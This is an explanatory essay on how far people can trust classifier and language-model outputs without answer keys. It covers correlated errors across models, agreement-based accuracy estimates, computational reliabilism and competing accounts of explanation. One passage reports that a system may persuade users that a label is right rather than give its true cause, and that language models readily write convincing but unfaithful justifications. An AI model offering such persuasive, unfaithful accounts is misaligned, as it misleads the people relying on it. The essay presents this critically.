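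If the errors are not independent, the calculation can be badly wrong without the agreement rates looking suspicious. Suppose each of the three apps errs on 30% of the photographs, and any two of them err together on 20%, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent. Each pair then agrees 80% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of about 11% for all three. If they all err on exactly the same 30%, they always agree, and the formula gives an error rate of zero.

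Classifiers trained on the same data may well make the same errors. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several methods, including one that trains a classifier twice with different random settings and uses the rate of disagreement between the two versions as the estimated error rate. On images of digits from new sources, its accuracy estimate was off by 24 points, compared with 3.5 for ATC.

Some methods relax the assumption. When the equations allow many solutions, Platanios and colleagues choose the one in which errors are as close to independent as possible. In their 2014 experiments, the resulting estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. In 2017, they introduced a different method that can also use logical constraints, for instance that nothing can be both a city and an animal. On two tasks that involved sorting noun phrases into such categories, its errors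 were 42% and 49% smaller than those of the 2014 method. The constraints account for only part of that gain, since the new method also had smaller errors on data without constraints. A developer can use such constraints only if she already knows something true about the subject.

### Large models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have tested models from different companies on questions that have answer keys and found that their errors are mostly not independent.

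*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Among the 349 models in a second collection, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated relationship gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

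Random choice is an imperfect baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. The study covers 38 models on ten benchmarks and measures how similar two models are by how well a program compresses their combined answers to unrelated prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore helps, but it does not make their errors independent. For a user who treats agreement as evidence, a shared error caused by a tempting wrong option is just as damaging as one caused by a common flaw in the models'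 training.

Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the best model. A user without the key might have picked a model that does worse than the vote.

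The reliability of unanimous answers depends on the questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on a fourth, written at specialist level. High confidence does not make such answers reliable either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got 15 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Both models tended to repeat those shared wrong answers when asked again.

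*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that agreement between models can beat process reward models, which are trained specifically to grade reasoning step by step. The paper also examines six science questions on which four models agreed on an answer that did not match the answer key. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four came from habits the models shared. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer in the key was per gram.

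Showing a model new evidence can reveal a few of the errors among its unanimous answers. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a test that gives a model retrieved evidence against its unanimous answer and checks whether the answer changes. For one medical model, 6.2% of unanimous answers were wrong. The evidence changed 15.4% of the wrong answers and 3.7% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, about 10 of the 62 wrong ones and 35 of the 938 right ones would change. An answer that changes has about a 22% chance of having been wrong, up from 6.2%, so it is worth checking. But the test would miss the other 52 errors. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without giving it any evidence, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested.

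### Challenges in place of an answer key

de Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, proposes a way to test a single classifier with no labelled data at all, which he calls the No-Data Algorithm. It assumes that the correct label depends on a known list of yes-or-no criteria, the rubric, and on some rule for combining them, which the person checking need not know. It also assumes two possible labels and inputs written as strings of 0s and 1s.

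For each input, the classifier under test must produce a second input that is similar under the rubric, along with a label. A checking program then chooses at random whether to check that the parts of the two inputs satisfy the same criteria or that the rubric gives the same result for both inputs as a whole. de Wynter calculates that a classifier without the knowledge it claims passes a round with probability 1/4, and so passes three rounds with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%.

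His experiments used 498 strings, with criteria such as "has an even number of ones" and a majority vote as the combining rule. The less accurate of the two classifiers passed the challenges more often. A decision tree, a small model trained on this task, passed for every string, but only 62.2% of its labels were right. OpenAI's o3-mini passed for 81.3% of the strings, and 99.8% of its labels were right. When de Wynter switched to strings with a different rubric, the pass rates fell to 4.8% for the decision tree and 28% for o3-mini, so the challenges did detect that the criteria were unfamiliar.

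He interprets a high pass rate with low accuracy as a sign that the classifier is probably "not lying; just wrong". This can happen because neither challenge checks the label, so a classifier that reversed all its labels would pass exactly as often. The experiments are also small, and the first version of the paper, from June 2025, has placeholders instead of numbers in a table comparing two language models.

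The need for a rubric is another obstacle with photographs of birds. To run the challenges on terns, someone would have to write down the criteria that separate the species and apply them to each picture, and anyone who could do that would have little need for the classifier.

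## When belief in a model's output is justified

Philosophers disagree about whether a low measured error rate is enough to justify believing a classifier's label, or whether the user must also be able to see how the classifier reached it.

The dispute began with computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek compare such processes with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can justify a theorem by checking its proof line by line, but nobody has the time or memory to do the same for a large computation. Durán and Formanek argue that a simulation's reliability can justify belief in its results without a check of every step. If such a check were required, scientists could not justify believing most of their simulations. The paper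 lists four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis (whether a result survives changes to the model), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

### Two definitions

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has since extended the argument to machine learning. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), he contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output.

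The first expresses the view he calls transparency. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and (b) she has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. LIME, one tool for showing the path, uses a simpler model to imitate a classifier's behaviour near one input. If a classifier outputs "flu" for a patient, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting for that label and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

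The second definition, *computational reliabilism*, holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. The person doesn't need an explanation of the output. A reliable system produces true outputs most of the time, and its makers and users must have built and maintained it in accordance with what Durán calls reliability indicators. He takes reliability to be a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, so a good past score of five lucky answers does not make an app reliable.

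This definition of transparency is weaker than most advocates of transparency would want. A developer who traced the tern label to the sand would have shown the path and would have reasons to believe in it, so by this definition she would be justified in believing the label. Advocates would presumably add that the path must run through features relevant to the species, such as the bill. The developer would then need to know enough about birds to tell which features are relevant.

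### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán compares reliability indicators to the reasons for trusting a microscope. Its makers applied the laws of optics, its user knows what to look for, and other scientists can judge her reports. He divides the indicators for algorithms into three types.

*Technical performance* includes accuracy, data collection and error handling. For example, the developers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Technical performance also includes failures, such as those of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses and whose makers had not tested its software thoroughly.

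*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well the algorithm incorporates established knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, used known relations between genes, diseases and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a version that proposes a drug from patterns in the data alone. He thinks researchers should not believe that output until they relate it to what they know about the disease and run clinical trials.

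The third type, the *social construction of reliability*, includes debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant community. After the baricitinib result came out, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes zoster. The original team largely accepted the warning, so the recommendation was sound for fewer patients.

Durán treats good technical performance as necessary but not sufficient. He also admits that he has no general rule for weighing indicators that conflict.

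### The network that sorted faces

His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network relied on facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the mouth.

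Wu and Zhang reported an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network scores the one from the "criminal" group as more "criminal" 95.4% of the time. Durán takes the figure to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but how many photographs it labels correctly depends on where its makers set the cut-off. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two would label about 88% of each group correctly. In a population where one person in a hundred belonged to the "criminal" group, only about 7% of the network's "criminal" labels would then be right, for the same reason that most positive virus tests were wrong among the airline travellers.

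Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the original labels were related to something in the photographs, but it doesn't show what. The labels record who has a conviction or is wanted, not who has committed a crime, so a wrongly convicted man counts as a criminal.

Durán argues that transparency can't justify these outputs. Wu and Zhang could identify the functions inside the network that account for its high score, but using them to justify outputs that the same functions computed would be circular. Durán is right on this point, because a complete account of how the network gets from a mouth to the label "criminal" gives no reason to think that the man is a criminal.

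But Wu and Zhang mostly relied on the AUC, which anyone can calculate by comparing the scores with the known labels, without knowing how the network works inside. Durán's own classification puts it under technical performance. Transparency might also have helped a critic, who would have a reason to reject the label if an explanation showed that it depended on the curve of a man's mouth. Durán acknowledges a similar reply in a footnote, and says he uses the example to contrast the two views, not to rank them.

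The example is also awkward for a reliabilist. A network that put 95% of new faces in the right group would usually be right, yet Durán holds that Wu and Zhang have no justification for calling someone a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurate the network is. He doubts that it would stay as accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. Most reliabilists would share that doubt, but a better test could remove it. He also objects that the network has no connection to any theory of crime, and more testing would not answer that objection.

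If the indicators are only evidence that a system is usually right, a large enough test could make up for the missing theory. But if they are part of what "reliable" means, a system can be right nearly every time without being reliable. Durán's verdict on the faces suggests the second view, which brings him partly back to asking for reasons.

Wu and Zhang made two claims that would be simpler to treat separately. A good test on representative photographs could support their claim that the network could tell which group a photograph came from, but no accuracy score could establish that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán himself compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Someone who used Ptolemy's astronomy to find Mars could still have been justified in believing its prediction.

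### Reliable over which cases?

Suppose a bird classifier is right on 95% of all bird photographs, 90% of tern photographs and 60% of tern photographs taken in low evening sun. A user's photograph of a tern in low evening sun belongs to all three groups, so it is unclear which figure determines whether her belief in the label is justified. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Reliabilists can't avoid it, because they hold that a belief is justified when the method that produced it is usually right, and how often a method is right depends on which cases are counted.

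Choosing the narrowest group does not work, because that group contains only this photograph. The classifier's reliability on it is either 0% or 100%, and finding out which would mean verifying the label. Groups that are nearly as narrow may contain too few labelled photographs to give a useful estimate. The user also can't recognise some of the most informative groups. She can see that the sun was low, but she can't tell that her photograph belongs with the elegant terns without already knowing the bird's species.

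Durán describes Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had been a success in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgment. He adds that IBM exaggerated many of its claims for the system. He concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

Durán argues in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) that an indicator that supports reliability in one setting supports it in another only if its methods and standards also hold there. A face-recognition system tested on uncovered faces, for example, loses its support when people start wearing surgical masks. Durán's rule is that users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the system. This is sensible advice for people who notice that conditions have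 changed, but it gives no method for choosing the range of cases in which to judge reliability. Durán quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who argues that any claim about reliability needs such a method.

### Rare errors with serious consequences

Humphreys also objected, in a 2020 talk that Durán reports, that a system can be right almost every time and still make an occasional error so bad that people should stop treating it as a source of knowledge. Such an error hardly changes the error rate, so judging a system only by how often it is right would overlook the problem. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition system that has always identified the right suspect and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

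Another of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the number was too large. The engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path. This is partly the generality problem again, because they relied on the module's record from a different range of flights.

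Durán's answer depends on the source of the error. If the error was random, users can attribute it to bad luck and keep trusting the system. To find out, they run the algorithm again under similar conditions, and if the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. By this test, nearly all of an image classifier's errors would count as systematic, because a trained classifier normally returns the same label each time it receives the same photograph. Users also have to recognise an output as an error before they have any reason to run the test.

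For systematic errors, Durán looks for a fault in the indicators. An indicator may not suit the new conditions, as with the surgical masks. It may also be the wrong indicator, which users must give up once a better one is available. Or an indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could tell those prescriptions from her own. For such cases, Durán gives more weight to the social indicator, so that the relevant community's judgment can override the system's record.

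In practice, that means a physician would have checked Kathryn's medical history. Durán says in a footnote that users need to check only critical outputs this way, such as an accusation of drug shopping. The policy is reasonable, but it means accepting much of Humphreys's point, because users no longer rely on the system's reliability alone when an error would do the most harm.

Durán's reply that one terrible error should not always end trust in a system is more convincing. Baricitinib could harm patients with weak immune systems, but he thinks BenevolentAI's recommendation remained sound for other patients. If one serious error were always disqualifying, hardly any instrument or human expert would count as reliable.

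### What the believer can check

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) accept much of computational reliabilism but think it leaves out the person who forms the belief. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, they discuss KIARA, a project to develop a robot that helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. Suppose its screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The algorithm is equally accurate for both, but the novice will end up with more false beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt therefore assess the reliability of the whole process, including the person's interpretation.

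Schmidt and Blatt also ask how often a process has to be right. "Most of the time" could mean 51%, which is far too low for a police officer using the robot's radiation map to search a suspected bomb laboratory. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, drawing on a well-known case about a man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. If he would pay only a small fine for depositing a cheque late, his memory seems good enough for him to know that the bank will be open. If missing the deposit would be disastrous, it seems he ought to check first. Other philosophers reply that the stakes change what he should do but not what he knows. On either view, someone should check a label before acting on it if a mistake would be disastrous.

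Their third proposal departs furthest from reliabilism. It requires the believer, or whoever answers for the belief, to have reasons she can assess for thinking the process reliable. According to Schmidt and Blatt, Durán and Formanek already ask for such reasons, so computational reliabilism was never a purely external view. Most users can't test a system themselves, so the reasons will usually come from certifiers, independent institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. A certifier would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main components and design choices, the problems its developers expect, and the steps they have taken to address them. This restores some transparency, though far less than an account of how the system reached each output would.

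The officer needs training for the same reason. He could misread a map that is working as intended if he doesn't know that it is designed for radiation from solid objects and that gamma rays can hide alpha or beta rays.

A strict reliabilist could object that this view confuses being justified with being able to show it. A child can see that a cup is on the table without knowing anything about the reliability of eyesight. The view may also lead to a regress, because the user would need reasons to trust the certifier, and then reasons to trust those reasons. Schmidt and Blatt can answer that their concern is how people ought to decide what to trust. Two users may have apps that look identical, one reliable and the other not. If reliability alone counts, only one user is justified in believing her app's labels, but neither can tell which one.

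### The ground truth behind the indicators

Computational reliabilism still needs ground truth, because its indicators depend on it at some point. Validation compares outputs with known answers, and a system's history counts in its favour only if someone checked which of its past outputs were right. Expert knowledge is useful because earlier experts tested their ideas against the world. Clinical trials, which Durán lists under the social indicator, produce new ground truth.

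A reliabilist can accept all of this without circular reasoning. She claims only that the user doesn't need the correct answer for this input, as long as someone has had correct answers for enough similar inputs. The claim is harder to defend where nobody has ever had correct answers for such inputs.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines such a case. Nobody can visit a black hole to check an image of it, and the sparse, noisy data from radio telescopes fit many different images. Astronomers would like to use machine learning because they are falling behind with the analysis. The first image, from data collected in 2017, came out in 2019, but an image from the 2018 data came out only in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method without explaining it, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

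As with the three bird apps, agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share the same errors. Doboszewski and Elder see a similar risk in simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Astronomers do not fully understand these simulations, and a machine learning method that draws on them can inherit their biases.

### From a good prediction to how the world works

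A scientist may want more from a model than correct outputs. She may hope that a reliable model, together with a faithful explanation of it, will reveal how the phenomenon itself works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that these two things are not enough. They write the relationship as

f ← h* ← g*,

where f is the true function behind the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates f, and g* is the explanation that approximates h*. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with the phenomenon's outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test examines whether the model gets its answers in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

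A model can predict another model's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently, so a faithful explanation of one may be wrong about the other. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. They give the same answer for every n, but a faithful explanation of the second would describe a multiplication and a division, which the first doesn't perform.

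Durán describes a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in patients' care. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be making the inference that Oh and Jin reject.

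They accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis. To support the hypothesis, scientists need something from outside the model, such as an established theory, evidence from systems whose structure they already know, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

Oh and Jin concede to reliabilists that a person may be justified in believing a model's prediction is approximately right without any explanation of why it is. Their argument therefore doesn't count against believing a label from a well-tested classifier, but it does count against Wu and Zhang's law of faces, and would even if the network had never made a mistake.

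### What the user on the beach would need

An advocate of transparency would want to know how the app arrived at "Caspian tern". The user should not believe the label if the app relied on the sand. If it relied on a heavy red bill, her belief is justified only if Caspian terns have such bills and this bird does too. Evening sun may have made this bird's bill look red, so an accurate report of what the app computed could still mislead her.

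A reliabilist would say she is justified if the app is usually right about photographs like hers, even though this label is wrong. But if "photographs like hers" means photographs of terns in low evening sun, a good record on birds in general may not be enough. Humphreys' objection hardly matters here, because mistaking one tern for another in a private notebook does no serious harm.

Schmidt and Blatt would ask what she can cite to support her belief. A published test by an independent body would be enough for the notebook, provided it covered terns. An error would matter more in a survey of breeding colonies, so if the survey's coordinator asks how she knows, she should be able to say who tested the app, on which birds and in what light.

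## Four accounts of what an explanation must supply

A published test can show how often an app is right about terns, but that record applies equally to all its tern labels. An explanation should add something about a single output, and researchers disagree about what. Some want a faithful report of what the model did. Others want good reasons for the answer, whether or not the model used them. Still others want to know why the model gave this label and not another. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her check the answer.

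### A faithful report of what the model did

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes two competing ideas of how people might understand a model, transparency and *post-hoc explanation*, which is an account produced after the model has given its output. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), each input, number and calculation in a transparent model makes intuitive sense, while a post-hoc explanation conveys the model's procedure in words, pictures or examples, without the details. Because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong, people who care most about faithfulness tend to prefer transparent models.

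Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that people can read directly. One of her examples is a list of three rules that a computer derived from criminal records. It predicts an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

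Anyone who has read the three rules has a faithful explanation of every output. A judge can see that the rules ignore how serious the current charge is, so she knows to weigh that herself. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short list also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

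Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. If the imitation matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box, so the two must differ somewhere. If they agree 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether her explanation belongs to the other 10%. An imitation can even reproduce nearly every output and still be unfaithful to how the black box works. In the data Rudin has studied, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation could predict arrests from race although the original model never used it. Concluding that the original model depends on race would then be a mistake, one Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made about COMPAS.

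Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, think this asks too much of a simple explanation, because no short explanation can be faithful to every aspect of a complicated model. It can still describe one aspect correctly, and a user can combine several such explanations. This answer is fair in principle, but *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds that few post-hoc methods give consistently faithful explanations.

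Suppose the bird app explains its label as "heavy red bill", but the model relied on the sand. Someone who wants a faithful report would reject that explanation, however sensible it sounds. Freiesleben and König argue that explanations should not be judged by how intuitive they look. Researchers often present a new method with a heatmap that marks the parts of a picture a person would look at, and invite readers to trust the model because of it. But if the model relied on the sand, a faithful heatmap would mark the sand and look wrong. A developer who judged by appearance might choose an unfaithful heatmap that marks the bill, and so miss the model's fault.

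*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) points out that an explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by describing a model accurately but in long lists of numbers that no human expert can interpret.

Critics of Rudin usually object that readable models don't exist for many tasks. Babic and colleagues favour such models where developers can build them, but doubt that a simple model can always match a complex one on images or text. Rudin replies that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and her team gained far more from reading the results and correcting the data. Her evidence is strongest for records with meaningful entries, such as age or the number of past offences. For photographs, she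 claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Even a readable bird classifier might not help the user on the beach identify the bird, but it would be more useful to a developer. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that had picked up the word "portable" in the images, which describes the equipment and not the patient's illness. A developer who discovers this knows what to fix, even without knowing which patients the network misclassified.

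### Good reasons, whatever the model used

Someone affected by a decision may care more about whether it was right than about how a model reached it. Biran and Cotton's definition of justification fits this priority, and Babic and colleagues defend it with the case of Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. LIME could give Tom a list of weighted factors, but because it approximates the model only around his own case, another patient might receive different ones. Tom also couldn't judge from the weights whether his place is fair. He would need to know how his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival compare with those of other patients.

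They also imagine an algorithm for the organ queue that weighs all the proper factors and then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could fully understand this algorithm, and that understanding would give them a reason not to trust it.

Babic and colleagues conclude that Tom has a right to a justification, not an explanation. But it is hard to separate the two completely. They say, for example, that we may want to insist that race never enters into the decision, whatever the consequences. Whether race entered into it is a fact about what the algorithm did, so a hospital whose justification includes the claim that race played no role needs a faithful report on at least that point.

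For the tern, "it has a heavy red bill" is a bad reason because this bird's bill is slender, but the user may well find it convincing.

Miller acknowledges that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it can have different goals. If the aim is to win a user's trust, he writes, persuading her that the decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling her its true cause. Such persuasion is dangerous when the decision is wrong. Suppose a program writes a paragraph in favour of whatever label the classifier outputs. If the label is "Caspian tern", the paragraph will be equally convincing whether the bird is a Caspian or an elegant tern, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds that the label is correct. Language models can easily write such paragraphs. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects to calling these texts explanations,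 because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output.

A defender of this account can answer that an argument with a false premise was never a good reason. Babic and colleagues would add that justifying a decision is a job for people, and they are sceptical of attempts to automate it. Both answers require someone who can tell good reasons from bad ones, which a hospital's ethics committee probably can but a beginner looking at a tern's bill can't. There is some evidence that ordinary users still benefit. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, built a system that uses knowledge of the subject to write justifications for people with no training in machine learning. They report that it significantly helped people decide whether predictions were accurate.

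### Why this label and not another

People rarely want every cause of an event. According to Miller's survey, they usually ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. He calls P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

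The main advantage of a contrastive explanation is that it can be short and still complete. In Miller's arthropod example, a program can explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" by saying that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its wings or eyes. The same answer fails if the foil is "fly", because flies also have six legs. In Miller's simplified table of features, beetles have two eyes and flies have five, and this is the only difference between them, so the program would have to mention the eyes. A user who names a foil also shows which part of the model's behaviour she doesn't understand.

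Rudin gives an example of an explanation that fails this test. She shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so neither explains why a model would choose the husky label over the flute label.

For the photograph on the beach, the useful question is why the app chose "Caspian tern" rather than "elegant tern". A good answer would cite the bill's thickness and leave out the black cap, which both species have. But the user has to know that elegant tern is the alternative to ask about. The app could choose the foil automatically by taking the label with the second-highest probability. If royal tern came second and elegant tern third, the explanation would cover why the bird is not a royal tern and never mention elegant tern, the right answer.

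Some philosophers also deny that every "why" has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. A more serious problem for the tern user is that a contrast can be clear and well chosen but false. For example, the app might tell her that this bird's bill is too heavy for an elegant tern when it isn't. Miller's account allows for this because it is mainly about which of the true causes to mention, and it doesn't test whether the label is correct.

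### The smallest change that would alter the output

Wachter and colleagues proposed a form of explanation that makes the contrast precise. A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a model f, an input x and a different label y′, it gives

the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y′.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if an applicant's income minus her debt is at least $30,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $21,000 falls short by $1,000. The lender can tell her that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, without revealing the rule. This kind of explanation also works for a black-box model, because anyone who can run it can search for such changes by trying different inputs.

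She would also have qualified with $1,000 more income. Which change is smaller depends on how one measures closeness, and Rudin objects that the answer may vary from person to person. One applicant may have savings to pay off the debt, while another may find it easier to work extra hours, and the lender's data may not show this difference.

Freiesleben and König report that Wachter and colleagues offered counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn how to get a better one. These purposes can conflict. Someone who wants to qualify next time gains nothing from hearing that she would have been approved if she were ten years younger, but if she suspects discrimination, she may need to know that her age mattered. Freiesleben and König think counterfactuals may be unsuitable for understanding the model because each one gives very limited insight. They also warn that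 many methods test a model on inputs unlike its training data, where its outputs mean little. A picture of a Caspian tern with an artificially thinned bill could be such an input.

The app's explanation might be that it would have output "elegant tern" if the bill had been a fifth thinner. That could be true of the model whether the bird is a Caspian or an elegant tern. It gives the user a reason to look at the bill, but she still needs a way to judge whether this one is thick enough for a Caspian.

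### A means of checking the answer

Fok and Weld limit their theory to situations where an AI recommends an answer for a single case, possibly with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They do not claim that explanations are useless for finding faults in a model or for audits. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues write in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that explanations rarely influence real-world workflows, which is a reason to look at how they are used in situations like this one.

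Fok and Weld set a high standard, *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Beating the unaided person is not enough, because if an AI is much better than its users, any explanation that makes them trust it more will raise their scores, even if they stop thinking about the answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues criticize earlier studies for the same reason. Those studies had found that explanations helped only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team.

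Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the *certificate* of an NP-complete problem, which is a solution that can be much easier to check than to find. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a method that always solves them quickly. One example is deciding whether the dots of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A network of 30 dots has 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible colourings. The certificate is a finished colouring that follows the rule, which anyone can check by looking at each line once.

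Their everyday example is a maze. If an AI predicts that there is a way through but gives no explanation, a person must trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI highlights a path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Solving a maze resembles an NP-complete problem in that checking an answer takes her much less work than finding one, but it is not NP-complete, since a computer can solve even a large maze quickly.

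The check can prove that a solution exists, but not that none does. A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it can't, and a bad colouring doesn't show that a good one is impossible.

An explanation can help without settling the matter. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path would still help, because the person would have little left to do. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, they expect no benefit from highlighting only the path to the exit the AI recommends, but they conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three would help. That seems right only if the person trusts the AI to have found the shortest paths, because following a path confirms that it is open but not that it is the shortest.

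A reader's ability to check an answer also depends more on the task than on the form of the explanation. For example, an AI can explain different kinds of answers by highlighting text. If it says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the answer from the highlight alone, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

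Fok and Weld calculate what perfect checking would achieve. Avery can sort pictures into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy, and her AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let her tell when it is right. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, the team is right with probability

a + (1 − a)h,

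which for Avery is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. This is always higher than both a and h, as long as neither is 0 or 1. So half of the theory, that perfect checks produce complementary performance, is close to arithmetic. The empirical claim is that explanations which don't allow a check rarely produce it.

### Twenty-nine results

To support that claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published studies, one for each task in each study. For each result, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI together outperformed either alone.

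| | Team beat both | Team did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enabled verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

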